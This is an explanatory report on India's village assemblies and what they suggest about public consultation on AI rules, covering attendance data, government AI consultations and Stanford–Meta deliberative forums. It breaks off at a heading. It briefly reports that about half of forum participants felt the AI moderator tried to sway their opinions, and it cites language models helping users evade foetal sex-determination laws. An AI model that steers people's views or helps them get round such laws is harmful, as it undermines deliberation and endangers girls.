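# Public input on AI rules in India: what the evidence from village assemblies shows

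## The gram sabha and the two questions to ask of it

A gram sabha is the assembly of all registered voters of an Indian village, or of the several villages that share one elected council. The council, or gram panchayat, calls the assembly and answers to it. Villagers use the meeting to ask for roads and water, to check the lists of households due for government houses or pensions, and to question the council about its spending. The assemblies have been part of India's constitution since 1993. *Gram Sabha* (Bowlsby and McKay, 2018) puts the rural population they serve at 840 million. Researchers have spent three decades recording who attends, who speaks, who gets a reply and what changes afterwards.

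Some governments and AI companies now ask members of the public what the rules for AI should be. A public input process is any organised way of asking people outside a government or company what a rule should be. An AI norm is a rule or standard, set by a state or a company, for how people may build and use AI systems or for how the systems behave. The gram sabha is India's longest test of asking the public in this way, so its record bears on whether a public input process on AI norms could work in a country with India's size, poverty and caste divisions.

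Gandhi wanted the new Indian republic to be a loose federation of self-reliant villages. B. R. Ambedkar, the main architect of the constitution and a campaigner for the castes treated as untouchable, called the village "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance". The constitution kept only one part of Gandhi's plan, Article 40, a non-binding instruction to the states to organise village councils. Karnataka, in the south, introduced twice-yearly village assemblies in 1985. Bowlsby and McKay report that councillors resented the public questioning and began holding meetings without notice or in places too small for the village. These evasions strengthened a movement to give the assemblies constitutional standing, which Parliament did in 1992 by passing the 73rd Amendment.

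### What the constitution fixes

The amendment took effect on 24 April 1993 as Part IX of the Constitution of India, *The Panchayats*. Article 243 defines the gram sabha as everyone on the electoral roll of a village within the council's area, and a state's governor may treat a group of villages as one village. Article 243A, a single sentence, provides that the assembly "may exercise such powers" as the state's legislature grants it. Part IX has no rule on how often the assembly must meet, how many people must attend, or whether the council must follow the assembly's decisions.

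Parliament set far stricter rules for the councils. Voters elect them directly for five years, and the next election must take place before the term runs out. Seats are reserved for the Scheduled Castes (officially listed groups historically subjected to untouchability) and the Scheduled Tribes (officially listed tribal communities) in proportion to their population. Women get at least a third of all seats and at least a third of council presidencies, and the reserved places rotate from one area to another. The assembly has no seats to reserve, so nothing in Part IX ensures that poor women are present, and their attendance depends on their own decision to come.

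Part IX does not automatically apply in the tribal regions that the constitution treats separately, or in Nagaland, Meghalaya and Mizoram, though legislators may extend it there. Cities come under a different part of the constitution, which provides for ward committees in larger municipalities but not for an assembly of all voters.

### Karnataka's rules

Because the constitution is so brief, state law sets the working rules, and Karnataka's are detailed enough to serve as the example. Under *The Karnataka Gram Swaraj and Panchayat Raj Act, 1993*, last amended in April 2026, assemblies must be held no more than six months apart. A president who fails to call one must pay the council Rs 1,000 and explain the failure at the next meeting, and an official calls the assembly instead. The quorum is one-tenth of the voters or 100 people, whichever is fewer. At least 30 percent of those attending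 must be women, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes must be represented in proportion to their numbers. If too few people come, the chair waits thirty minutes and then adjourns to another day. The adjourned meeting needs no quorum.

The cap of 100 keeps the quorum low. *Citizen Participation in Village Assembly Meetings and Service Delivery* (Manjula, 2025) gives average council populations of about 6,300 to 8,100 across nine Karnataka districts, so a quorum can be as little as 1.2 to 1.6 percent of residents. Neighbouring Kerala requires a tenth of the voters, with no such cap, and 50 people even after an adjournment, according to Manakkad Grama Panchayat's *Gramasabha / Wardsabha*.

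One council may also cover many villages, with an average of ten in Kolar district. When Karnataka held a single assembly for the whole area, Manjula writes, vulnerable groups had too small a share in the meetings that made the key decisions. To remedy this, a state working group proposed the ward sabha, a smaller assembly of the voters of one ward, in 2002, and the legislature adopted it the following year. The ward sabha meets at least a month before the gram sabha, needs a fifth of its voters or twenty people to attend, and sends its priorities to the larger meeting. In 2016 the state added a still smaller assembly for hamlets of 100 to 350 people.

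All these meetings deal mostly with local, material needs. People ask for streetlights, drains, wells and taps. They review the lists of candidates for welfare benefits, and in Karnataka the gram sabha's list is binding on the council and the government above it. They also propose projects for the village's development plan. In special October and April meetings, Karnataka's assemblies may also discuss the budget and the past year's accounts. Governments use the meetings for their own purposes too. In one Tamil Nadu meeting, an official pressed women to build toilets with a Rs 500 subsidy and borrow the rest from their self-help group, a small savings and credit group, usually of women, through which governments often reach villagers. The villagers shouted back that they could not afford it.

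### One meeting from notice to resolution

Villagers in Karnataka learn of an assembly by drum, public announcement or pamphlet, or from the council's members and staff. The transcripts in *Political Construction, State Enactments, and Citizen Performances*, a chapter of Sanyal and Rao's book *Oral Democracy* (2018), show most clearly what happens next. Sanyal, at Florida State University, and Rao, at the World Bank, worked from recordings made in the early and mid-2000s.

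Their typical case from Bidar, a low-literacy district of Karnataka, is a forty-minute meeting at Betagery attended by forty villagers. It began with check dams, small barriers that hold back monsoon rain. The council secretary reported that one dam was finished and that there was provision for another. A villager did not want it, but the government engineer answered that they could not refuse. Somebody proposed using the money to clear silt instead, and the engineer replied that silt came under a different scheme. The secretary then invited the villagers to choose the site. The engineer planned to pile the earth from the digging at the side, but villagers wanted it used to widen the road. The secretary accepted, and the president called out "Agreed!" After that people talked over one another and some left for work.

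The villagers got their way on the earth but not on the dam, because the money was already tied to a dam before anyone asked them. When a public input process offers participants a choice of details, the main decision may likewise have been made already.

Under the present Act, an official must record such a decision in the minutes and film the proceedings. A resolution passes by a majority of those present and voting, and the council must treat it as its own and carry out the assembly's wishes in their order of priority. All of this, however, depends on available funds and government guidelines. Villagers may later demand to know what the council did about the resolution, and the reasons for any council decision. Betagery's forty people would fall short of today's quorum in any assembly of more than 400 voters, but adjourning the meeting would have solved that.

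### A quarter of a million assemblies, unequal in money and powers

India's central government can call gram sabhas across the country on a single day. Officials scheduled more than 242,000 special gram sabhas for Gandhi's birthday, 2 October 2026, according to Webindia123's *Special gram sabhas held across India on Gandhi Jayanti* (2026). India has more than 255,000 village councils. The 242,000 figure counts entries on two government portals and doesn't measure attendance. Central ministries supplied much of the agenda, including drinking water, land rights and livelihoods, and the meetings included a reading of the government's achievements over twelve years. The day also opened the yearly People's Plan Campaign, in which councils prepare their development plans. The central government took that name from Kerala's 1996 programme, which gave local governments a large share of the state's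 plan money to spend through public planning.

New national schemes reach villages through the same councils. In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Rural Development held district meetings to explain a 2025 rural jobs law to council representatives, according to Odisha Diary's *Awareness on the VB-G RAM G Act Expanded Across the Country* (2026).

What an assembly can decide depends heavily on the state. The government told Parliament that the powers of village heads vary from state to state and that it keeps no central record of them. The closest thing to a national comparison is a ranking that the Indian Institute of Public Administration prepared for the Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which released it in February 2025. It scores states on their councils' legal framework, functions, money, staff, training and accountability. Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu ranked highest, and Uttar Pradesh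 and Bihar had improved most, according to The CSR Journal's *New Index on Panchayats Released by Union Ministry of Panchayati Raj*. The researchers studied only 172 panchayats, a small share of the total, so the broad order is more reliable than any state's exact rank.

The Sixteenth Finance Commission, which advises on how the central government shares its revenue, recommended raising grants to rural local bodies across India from about Rs 400 per person a year to nearly Rs 950 for 2026–31. A council area of 7,000 people would receive at most Rs 6.7 million a year.

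Sanyal and Rao tested whether these differences in state policy change what happens in the meeting, or whether some regions simply have a stronger habit of public argument. In 1956 India redrew its southern states along language lines, dividing areas that had shared rulers, languages and caste structures for centuries. Sanyal and Rao compared 162 assemblies in 137 villages on either side of the new borders. In Chittoor, in Andhra Pradesh, which then passed almost no money down to its councils, a meeting lasted between fifteen minutes and an hour. A handful of people recited complaints and the president promised to forward them. Across the border in Dharmapuri, in Tamil Nadu, government officers attended, a clerk read out an agenda of up to twenty items, and villagers argued with the officers about them. The comparison cannot rule out every other difference between the two places, but it makes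 state policy the most likely cause of the contrast.

Most of the detailed studies of gram sabhas took place in Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, the states that lead the official ranking. The ordinary Indian gram sabha is therefore probably weaker than those described in the research.

### Legitimate and informative

A public input process can succeed or fail in two separate ways. It is legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to accept the result, because they had a fair chance to take part, were listened to, and got a reasoned answer. It is informative when decision-makers can use the result to learn something true about the views or experience of the whole population, including people who stayed at home.

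A meeting can help make a decision legitimate without showing what the village thinks. At Belakuni, also in Bidar, a government officer spent five and a half hours going through the council's accounts in public, and only five villagers came. One of them asked how anybody could believe in work for which there was no voucher, and the officer told the secretary to record the item as outstanding. The audience could not follow much of the bookkeeping. Still, the officer invited challenges, replied to them and asked for the villagers' approval, which is a good deal of what legitimacy requires. The meeting was almost useless as a guide to opinion in Belakuni, because five people who choose to sit through an audit are unlikely to resemble their neighbours.

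The opposite case is a good random survey of households that a ministry files away. It could inform officials, but the households would get no reply. An assembly at Erikambattu, in Chittoor, was partly like this. Villagers said they had no roads, no bus, no houses and, above all, no water. Then one of them alleged malpractice in the issue of forty-one ration cards, which entitle families to subsidised food. The president replied, "I think we can conclude the meeting now," and it ended without an answer for the villagers. An attentive official would still have learned more about the village, though only from those who had spoken.

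Two common problems, attendance selection and elite capture, weaken assemblies on these tests. Attendance selection is the difference between those who come to a meeting and those who stay away, and it distorts what an official can learn even if the meeting is fair. Low turnout worries the government enough that it published a national study of it in July 2026, according to Odisha Diary's *National Study Report on Low Participation in Gram Sabha Across States/UTs Released* (2026). Elite capture happens when richer, higher-caste or better-connected people use a public process to steer decisions or benefits to themselves. It weakens assemblies on both tests, because it silences some of the people in the room and presents the wishes of the others as the village's.

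### Why the evidence bears on AI rules

Village assemblies are very likely the largest body of evidence on how poor, unequal and often illiterate populations fare when asked what should be done. Of Sanyal and Rao's 162 meetings, 68 took place in villages where less than a third of people were literate, which meant only that they could sign their names. No village assembly has authority over AI norms, and a drain is easier to discuss than software, but on any subject poor people may not come, may not dare to speak in front of their landlord or an official, and may not get a reply.

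The *Conclusion* of *Oral Democracy* points out that theorists of public deliberation have largely given up on mass meetings in favour of small, specially designed forums. The best known is the citizens' assembly by lot, a group chosen at random to mirror the population, which is briefed and given time for discussion before it reports. Random selection deals with much of the attendance problem, but it shuts out almost everyone, while a gram sabha is open to every voter. Like any likely consultation on AI, the gram sabha is also induced participation, which a government or donor starts and organises from outside, as opposed to participation that citizens begin for themselves.

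Sanyal and Rao are hopeful about the gram sabha, with reservations. They found that a form of deliberative democracy is possible where few people can read, and that villagers sometimes raised matters well outside the council's powers, such as global trade. But they saw little careful weighing of preferences anywhere but Kerala, and much of the talk was about benefits for the speaker's own household. Where more people could read, the meetings depended less on a few opinion leaders.

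The word "poor" needs some care here because India is not a low-income country by the World Bank's definition. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) does not list India among the six countries that changed income class for July 2026 to June 2027, so India remains lower-middle income. Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026* (2026) gives that band as $1,176 to $4,635 of national income per person. The national average hides the poor households that matter most to this question. Of the 2,232 village households in Manjula's 2017 Karnataka data, 58 percent lived mainly by wage labour and 93 percent held the ration card meant for families below the poverty line.

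## How Indians are asked about AI now

Indians currently have two main ways to have a say in the rules for AI, neither of which involves the gram sabha. The central government publishes a document online and takes written comments. Technology companies, working mostly with Stanford University, recruit a few hundred people at a time to discuss AI on video calls and fill in a questionnaire before and after.

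### What a ministry owes the people it consults

Written consultation is based on the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, which a committee of senior civil servants adopted in January 2014. The law ministry set it out in a letter to all departments on 5 February that year, according to Conventus Law. A ministry that wants a new law must first publish the draft online and in other media, along with the reasons for it, its broad cost, and an assessment of its effects on the environment, fundamental rights and people's livelihoods. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. Afterwards, the ministry publishes a summary of the comments and shares it with the parliamentary committee that examines the bill, according to PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that follows Parliament.

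On paper, the policy provides much of what makes a process legitimate. Anyone may write in, the ministry gives its reasons beforehand, and it has to report what people told it. According to Frontdesk, a website that lists the policy's points, the ministry must also explain the draft in simple language. The ministry may hold meetings too, but it decides how many people to involve and how.

Exceptions weaken the policy on pre-legislative scrutiny. A department can publish a bill's summary and objectives instead of its text, as Law and Other Things' *New Policy on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of Bills* noted soon after the policy appeared. The policy also has no legal force, which has limited its effect, according to The Hindu. Two opposition members once asked in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, how many bills of the previous five years had gone to the public for the full 30 days.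 Kiren Rijiju, then law minister, replied that every ministry had to follow the policy, but he also cited a paragraph of the government's procedural manual that lets ministries skip the consultation, according to LatestLY. Karnataka, by contrast, fines a village council president who fails to call an assembly.

Outside groups have started to rate government consultations. Civis, an Indian nonprofit that encourages people to comment on draft laws, uses ten criteria, listed in The Leap Blog (2025). The first few cover whether the consultation document justifies the proposal and whether an ordinary reader can follow it.

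### The AI governance guidelines

India's present AI framework came out of a written consultation. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a subcommittee in November 2023 to look for gaps in existing rules, and put the subcommittee's report online for comment on 6 January 2025. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme.

Sources differ on how many replied. Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' notes, gives more than 2,500 submissions. BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines* reports that Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of over 650 inputs. Perhaps some 650 organisations and individuals made 2,500 separate comments between them, but that is a guess. Even the larger figure comes to about one submission for every 560,000 Indians. The people who comment on a policy report are those who heard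 about it, could read it and thought it worth the time, which is a severe form of attendance selection.

In the official announcement, Singh called the inputs "a clear sign of strong engagement across sectors" and said that a second committee had reviewed them and refined the text (Press Information Bureau, 2025). "Sectors" refers to industries and institutions, so the phrase doesn't show whether the ministry heard from people in Bihar as well as Bengaluru, or from women who rely on ration cards.

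The 2014 policy was of little help to people who wanted a reply. It covers bills, rules and regulations but not guidelines, so the duty to publish a summary of comments did not clearly apply. Some respondents put their own submissions online. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, published its comments on the January report. It welcomed the report as a first step and hoped for further rounds of public comment.

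The ministry issued the final guidelines on 5 November 2025. BOOM reported that they kept the main direction of the January draft, which had favoured self-regulation, and that the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the focus was on using existing laws. The comments may well have improved the details, but they did not change the decision not to write a new AI law, just as a villager's opposition did not stop the check dam at Betagery.

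### The summit, the deepfake rules and a late consultation paper

The government asked for comments more openly before the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the latest in a series of international meetings that Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) trace from Bletchley, in England, to Delhi. On MyGov, its website for citizens' suggestions, the government invited anyone to comment on the summit's themes, priorities and outcomes. At one point the page showed 526 submissions, which any visitor could read. The invitation was in English, but one person replied in a mixture of Hindi and English, proposing AI tutors and chatbots that would teach children in their local language.

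Of the government's AI consultations, this one was probably the closest to a gram sabha, because people named a need in their own words and others could see what they had written. Unlike in a gram sabha, officials did not have to respond.

In August 2026 the ministry proposed changes to the Information Technology Rules to deal with deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings). Platforms would have to label AI-generated content and take down unlawful AI content within three hours, according to *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The 2014 policy covers these changes because they are rules, so the ministry ought to publish a summary of the public's comments.

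A much larger consultation is overdue. On 8 October 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a paper on AI regulation within a month. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists its themes as safety, a human-first approach, skilling, inclusivity and restrictions on harm. Two weeks later, according to *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (EconoTimes, 2026), Vaishnaw said AI's risks now warranted a law and the paper would gather views from citizens as well as industry. Only months earlier, the government had seen no need for a law across all sectors.

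By 6 December the ministry had still not released the consultation paper. It attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That is a fair reason to rewrite a paper on AI. But if the ministry then allows only the minimum 30 days for responses, groups that work with people who don't read policy documents will have one month to explain the paper, hold meetings and write up the answers. A month is plenty for companies and law firms that already follow the subject.

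### Is it only for show?

Critics have said for some time that this kind of participation is symbolic. At a session of the Delhi summit, policymakers, academics and civil society leaders debated whether it is symbolic at a time when AI deployment is speeding up, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Policy Debate Turns to Power and Enforcement*.

The complaint is stronger when one considers who could be harmed. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, covers the use of generative AI to dehumanise religious minorities, AI surveillance by the state, the use of algorithms in elections, and systems that exclude people from public services. Gram sabhas are used to dealing with the last of these. A woman whose name has disappeared from a list of households due for a pension can ask the assembly why. She is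 very unlikely to have sent the ministry a comment on AI governance, though her experience would have been more useful to it than another submission from a trade association.

In the Rajya Sabha, a member from the opposition Trinamool Congress has proposed that the law ministry keep a public dashboard of bills sent out for comment, with dates and links to the drafts. A minister introducing a bill would lay the summary of comments before Parliament or explain why nobody had been consulted, but would not have to agree with the comments.

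Officials reply, in effect, that the government did consult the public. They point to the number of submissions, the second committee, and a policy that every ministry is supposed to follow. All of that is true, and it shows that people could write in. The critics are asking what happened to the comments, and the public record on this is so thin that official and published counts of them differ by a factor of four.

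India is not unusual in this. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, a middle-income democracy much smaller than India. It uses a standard scale of public participation that runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them. All three governments did little more than explain the issues, collect comments and acknowledge them. Colombia's science ministry credited the public with "improving" its final draft, but neither Colombia nor the United States documented how officials had responded to the comments. India's consultation on the guidelines reached about the same point on the scale.

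### Forums by invitation

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs forums with Meta and other companies in which the organisers choose the participants, avoiding the most obvious fault of written comments. Polling firms recruit the sample, the organisers randomly assign people to deliberate or to join a control group that only fills in the questionnaires, and participants are paid, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses three of the lab's earlier events. The participants study briefing materials, then talk in groups of eight to ten on a video platform. An AI moderator manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people to speak and intervenes if anyone is abusive. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts. Meta says it helps with devices, internet connections and childcare where people need them.

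Indians have taken part in three of these forums on AI. In the first, in October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, should remember people's preferences and approach them. Each country deliberated separately on nineteen proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* appears to describe the Indian part. A baseline survey reached 1,068 people, and 271 completed the second questionnaire after deliberating. Approval rose most, by 17.9 percent, for letting users select and update what an AI system remembers about them. Participants became more favourable towards AI that prompts the user and less favourable towards agents that act on their own without making clear what they are doing.

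The second forum, in November 2025, was a joint effort by Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, with 503 participants from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, though less so if the user had to approve the final step. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses. Academics from Ashoka University and from Jodhpur were among those who checked the briefing materials for balance. The published summary combines the two countries' results, so it does not show Indian participants' views separately.

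### Who the 261 were

The third forum, also in November 2025, was about AI glasses, which can film and interpret whatever the wearer is looking at. Meta makes such glasses. For this forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has published full results for India, which show who took part.

The lab describes its 261 Indian participants as representative of the general population, but that is hard to accept. Men made up 62 percent, the same share were under 35, and 45 percent had a degree. Fewer than one in ten had left school before earning a high school certificate. Only 18 percent, or about 46 people, lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. If the share of women was the same among rural participants as in the whole group, about 18 of them were women. The discussion was in Hindi, which also excluded many people in Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu.

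Some of the skew arose after recruitment. The control group matched the deliberators on age, sex and place of residence but had noticeably less schooling. If the lab assigned people at random here too, less educated people most likely dropped out more often when the task was to talk for hours on video rather than just answer a survey.

The lab found no significant difference between how urban and rural participants rated the proposals, but with 46 rural participants, it could have detected only a large difference.

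### What they thought, before and after

Participants rated each proposal separately. On who should decide how people use AI glasses in public places, the share in support moved as follows.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should decide | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| People should decide for themselves, following social norms | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| Companies should decide | 57.6% | 53.3% |
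| The AI assistant on the glasses should decide | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| There should be no rules | 42.2% | 37.0% |

Opinion shifted most clearly away from letting the AI decide. After discussion, support for glasses that record whenever the AI chooses, without asking the wearer, fell from 52.5 to 39.4 percent. Support for keeping the wearer in control stayed at about 81 percent, which suggests that most people already held that view and the discussion didn't change their minds.

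Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that Indians showed "a slight preference" for governments deciding in public places, where Americans favoured the individual. The gap between the top two rows of the table is under three points, too small for a sample of this size to establish. A bigger problem is that after two rounds of questions and much discussion, there were still majorities for each of governments, individuals and companies deciding. These answers can be reconciled, since a government could set limits within which people choose. But some participants may have tended to agree with whatever the questionnaire proposed, and a company seeking support for a particular policy could find a majority for it here.

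After deliberating, participants understood some AI concepts better, but not all. The share who could pick the best description of "frontier AI", the most advanced models, rose from 57 to 75 percent. Understanding of hallucination, when a model makes up false statements, rose from 39 to 48 percent. Only 16 percent could identify what kind of data language models use, and that share did not rise. The lab compared the control group's opinions with the deliberators' at the start, but its India report does not give the control group's answers at the end. Readers therefore can't check how much of the change came from the deliberation itself.

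About 93 percent of participants rated the event valuable, and over 90 percent said everyone had an opportunity to take part. Few people who have watched a gram sabha would say that of one. But 51 percent agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. That finding deserves more attention than the lab gives it, because the platform's moderator is an AI system and the subject was how far to trust AI.

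### What Meta does with the answers

Meta chooses the topics and has no legal obligation to act on the results. The proposals about AI glasses covered when the glasses should record and who should set the rules. Nobody asked the 261 participants whether such glasses should be sold, or whether a company should put its effort into something else. A gram sabha's agenda is often fixed in advance too, but villagers can and do interrupt to shout about water.

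After its 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acts on the results, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab promised to hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. This is more than India's ministry has promised the people who commented on its guidelines. As a result of a forum on harassment in its virtual worlds, Meta also gave creators a tool that detects and mutes abusive speech.

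There is less evidence that the Indian forums influenced Meta's decisions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings and calls them a "helpful perspective", but names no decision that came from them. For the forum on glasses, Meta reports that its product teams receive briefings. Companies take years to build products, so the forums may still have an effect. For now, a participant in Lucknow would have trouble finding out whether the weekend forum had made any difference.

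### Public input into how models behave

AI companies also set norms by deciding how their models answer people, and Indians have had very little say in those decisions. The best-known attempt to involve the public was by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of AI, had about 1,000 people draft a "constitution" of principles for an AI model. The participants were American adults, so the project did not consult Indians.

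AI rules drafted without Indians can miss harms that matter in India. India restricts the use of ultrasound scans to discover the sex of a foetus, because some parents would abort a girl. In *AI + Democracy*, Divya Siddarth (2025) of the Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of language models that help users get round these laws. A thousand Americans drafting principles would probably not have thought of this problem, which a health worker in Haryana would think of at once.

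The Collective Intelligence Project has begun a pilot in India with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for language data, in which communities judge how well advanced models do on matters of social impact. The organisers found it difficult to get meaningful input from people directly, so they work through civil society organisations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the project's evaluations have given the Indian government independent assessments of AI models for oversight and procurement. Groups that already work in a place may well reach people whom a polling firm misses, but they also choose whom to bring, and villages without such a group will not be asked.

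## Who comes to the meeting

People choose whether to attend a gram sabha, so how much an official can learn from one depends on how much those who attend differ from those who don't. The central government does not keep data on whether the meetings take place or reach their quorum, according to a minister's reply in the Rajya Sabha (2022). In August 2026 a parliamentary committee concluded that participation was declining and that gram sabhas were becoming largely ceremonial in many areas, according to *Effectiveness of the Implementation of Constitution 73rd Amendment Act* (Bharti, 2026). The committee may well be right, but without national figures it had little basis for measuring a decline.

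### Households, people and heads

Researchers have counted attendance in three ways, with results that are far apart.

The most generous way to measure attendance is to ask households whether any member has attended a gram sabha. Manjula did this in Karnataka in 2017 and found that 33.6 percent of households had sent someone. One visit by one person was enough for a household to count, and Manjula mentions no time limit, so a visit from years earlier may have counted too.

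Other researchers ask individuals how many meetings they attended. *Political Participation in Rural India* (Borooah and Tagat, 2015) used a 2006 survey of 18 states that asked people to recall their attendance over three council terms, going back to about 1994. On average, respondents reported attending five of the roughly eight meetings held each term, which is hard to believe. The survey covered 8,652 households, but only 8,586 people answered the gram sabha questions, so there was probably about one respondent per household, most likely whoever dealt with the council. Few people can also remember a decade of meetings accurately.

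A head count at a single meeting is the strictest measure of attendance. In 2025 the northern state of Haryana raised its quorum to 40 percent of voters at the first attempt, 30 percent at the second and 20 percent at the third. *Revitalizing Gram Sabha in India* (Jha and Hussain, 2026) followed five councils in the state's Nuh district in January 2026. Two reached 20 percent on the third attempt, and the other three failed even then. Village heads said that 40 percent was unrealistic because joint families think sending one member is enough.

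If every household had three voters and sent one, turnout would be only a third, and the meeting would miss Haryana's first quorum even though every household was represented. The same arithmetic shrinks Manjula's figure of a third of households. An average council area in Kolar has about 1,600 households and 7,200 residents. If a third of the households each sent one person to the same meeting, about 540 people would be there, or 7.5 percent of residents. Actual attendance is almost certainly lower, because those households did not all go on the same day. A third of a village's households could take part even if only one adult in twenty came to a meeting, so anyone who consults villagers about AI should publish the head count along with the size of the electoral roll.

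### Karnataka in 2017

Manjula's survey is more useful for showing who attends than how many do. Interviewers visited one village in each of 154 council areas across nine districts. In each village they chose about fifteen households by systematic random sampling, which usually means taking names at regular intervals from a list. Because they sampled households rather than meetings, the survey includes people who don't attend.

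| Households | Attended a gram sabha | Attended a ward sabha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.6% | 19.1% |
| Scheduled Castes and Tribes | 30.6% | 17.0% |
| Other Backward Castes | 34.9% | 20.7% |
| Religious minorities | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Dominant castes | 30.9% | 16.3% |
| In Dakshina Kannada, the most developed district | 57.0% | 39.0% |
| In six districts of average development | 28.7% | 14.9% |
| In two poorly developed districts | 31.7% | 17.7% |

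Attendance was lower at the ward sabha than at the gram sabha in every group, although Karnataka created the ward sabha to give vulnerable people a larger share in decisions. Villagers may prefer the gram sabha because it normally makes the important decisions.

The dominant castes, meaning here the Lingayats, Vokkaligas and Reddys, hold much of the land and political power, but they attended no more often than the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. They may still have more influence, because a landowner who knows the council president has other ways of getting a drain repaired.

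The high attendance among religious minorities is less surprising given that most of the minority households were in Dakshina Kannada, where everybody attends more. Manjula plausibly credits the district's education and civic awareness. But Dakshina Kannada is the only district in its development category, so the survey can't separate the effect of development from that of other features of the district. Need for services is an unlikely explanation, because houses there are scattered over hilly country, many families use their own wells, and most households said that the council provided them with no streetlights, piped water or drains.

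Manjula then estimated how each characteristic relates to attendance when the others stay the same. For a household with the average one-in-three chance of having sent someone to a gram sabha, living mainly by wage labour lowers the chance to about 27 percent, and having a woman at its head lowers it to about 20 percent. Either belonging to a self-help group, youth club or similar body or trusting the council to look after the household's interests raises it to about 42 percent.

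The first two effects are easy to understand. A labourer who attends a meeting may lose a day's pay. A household headed by a woman often has no man to send, and Manjula cites earlier research in Karnataka that found women typically stayed away even when they knew about the meeting.

Attendees trust the council more than villagers overall do, but this difference is harder to interpret. People may attend because they already trust the council, or they may have come to trust it after a meeting went well.

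Dissatisfied people do not reliably turn up to complain either. About 61 percent of households rated their drains as poor or said they had none, yet those who rated them poor were less likely to attend than others. Manjula suggests that people do not connect bad drains with illness. They may equally have complained before and given up. The attendance estimate does not control for district, so differences between districts could explain part of the link. An official who judged the drains by the complaints at meetings would probably underestimate the problem.

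### Whether the poor come more or less

An earlier survey in the southern states, by the economists Timothy Besley, Rohini Pande and Vijayendra Rao, found that landless and low-caste people were more likely than others to attend. Manjula found no clear effect of caste, but lower attendance among wage labourers. The results of the 2006 survey are closer to Manjula's. Borooah and Tagat found no significant difference between caste groups in the number of meetings attended, and illiterate people went as often as graduates. But agricultural labourers attended 4.8 meetings per term, compared with 5.2 for pensioners, students and other dependants, a small but statistically significant difference.

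The poor have the strongest reason to come when the assembly is drawing up a welfare list. A family hoping for a government house could lose its place by staying away, a risk that a landowner who doesn't qualify doesn't face. This incentive varies from village to village and over time. Manjula notes that the earlier researchers found assemblies choosing the beneficiaries in only about a fifth of villages. By 2017 nearly all of Manjula's households already held the ration card for poor families, so few of them could gain one by attending.

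Much of the apparent effect of caste on attendance within Karnataka comes from where people live. In Manjula's first estimate, Scheduled Caste and Tribe households were slightly less likely to attend, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When Manjula controlled for whether a household lived in Dakshina Kannada, the difference fell to almost exactly zero. A survey that covers a different mix of districts can therefore show a caste gap in either direction, even if neighbours of different castes attend at the same rate.

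Research that Manjula cites found that attendance in Karnataka improved after the national rural jobs scheme began, perhaps because labourers could now ask for paid work at meetings. That should have brought in more wage labourers, so the scheme can't explain why they attended less than others in 2017. The 2025 rural jobs law may change attendance again.

The surveys also measured different things. A landless family may live from a shop or a son's salary, and a family with a small plot may depend on daily wages. The welfare lists seem the most important of these explanations. Labourers give up more to attend than most of their neighbours do, so they are the first to stop coming when a meeting offers them nothing.

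### The national study of 2026

The National Institute of Rural Development and Panchayati Raj, a government institute in Hyderabad, has since studied why turnout is low across the country. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj commissioned the study, and a member of NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, was due to release it on 30 June 2026, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog set to release report on strengthening Gram Sabha participation* (2026).

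The Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *National Study on Low Participation in Gram Sabha* surveyed nearly 7,800 people in about 400 councils across 26 states and union territories. The largest barrier to participation was work and lack of time, at 55.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for poor awareness and communication. On work, 42 percent mentioned busy schedules and 30 percent mentioned farming. When asked who was least represented, respondents named migrant households (17.6 percent), young people (16.7 percent), the elderly (15.8 percent) and women (13.4 percent). These figures appear to be shares of the answers, so they don't show that women attend more than young people do.

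Civilsdaily's *Low Gram Sabha Turnout*, a summary for civil service candidates, reports that 94 percent of people knew about the meetings and 83 percent knew they had a right to take part, but only 59 percent understood the quorum and other procedures. It also reports that 47 percent had attended only one or two meetings in the previous year.

### How far to trust it

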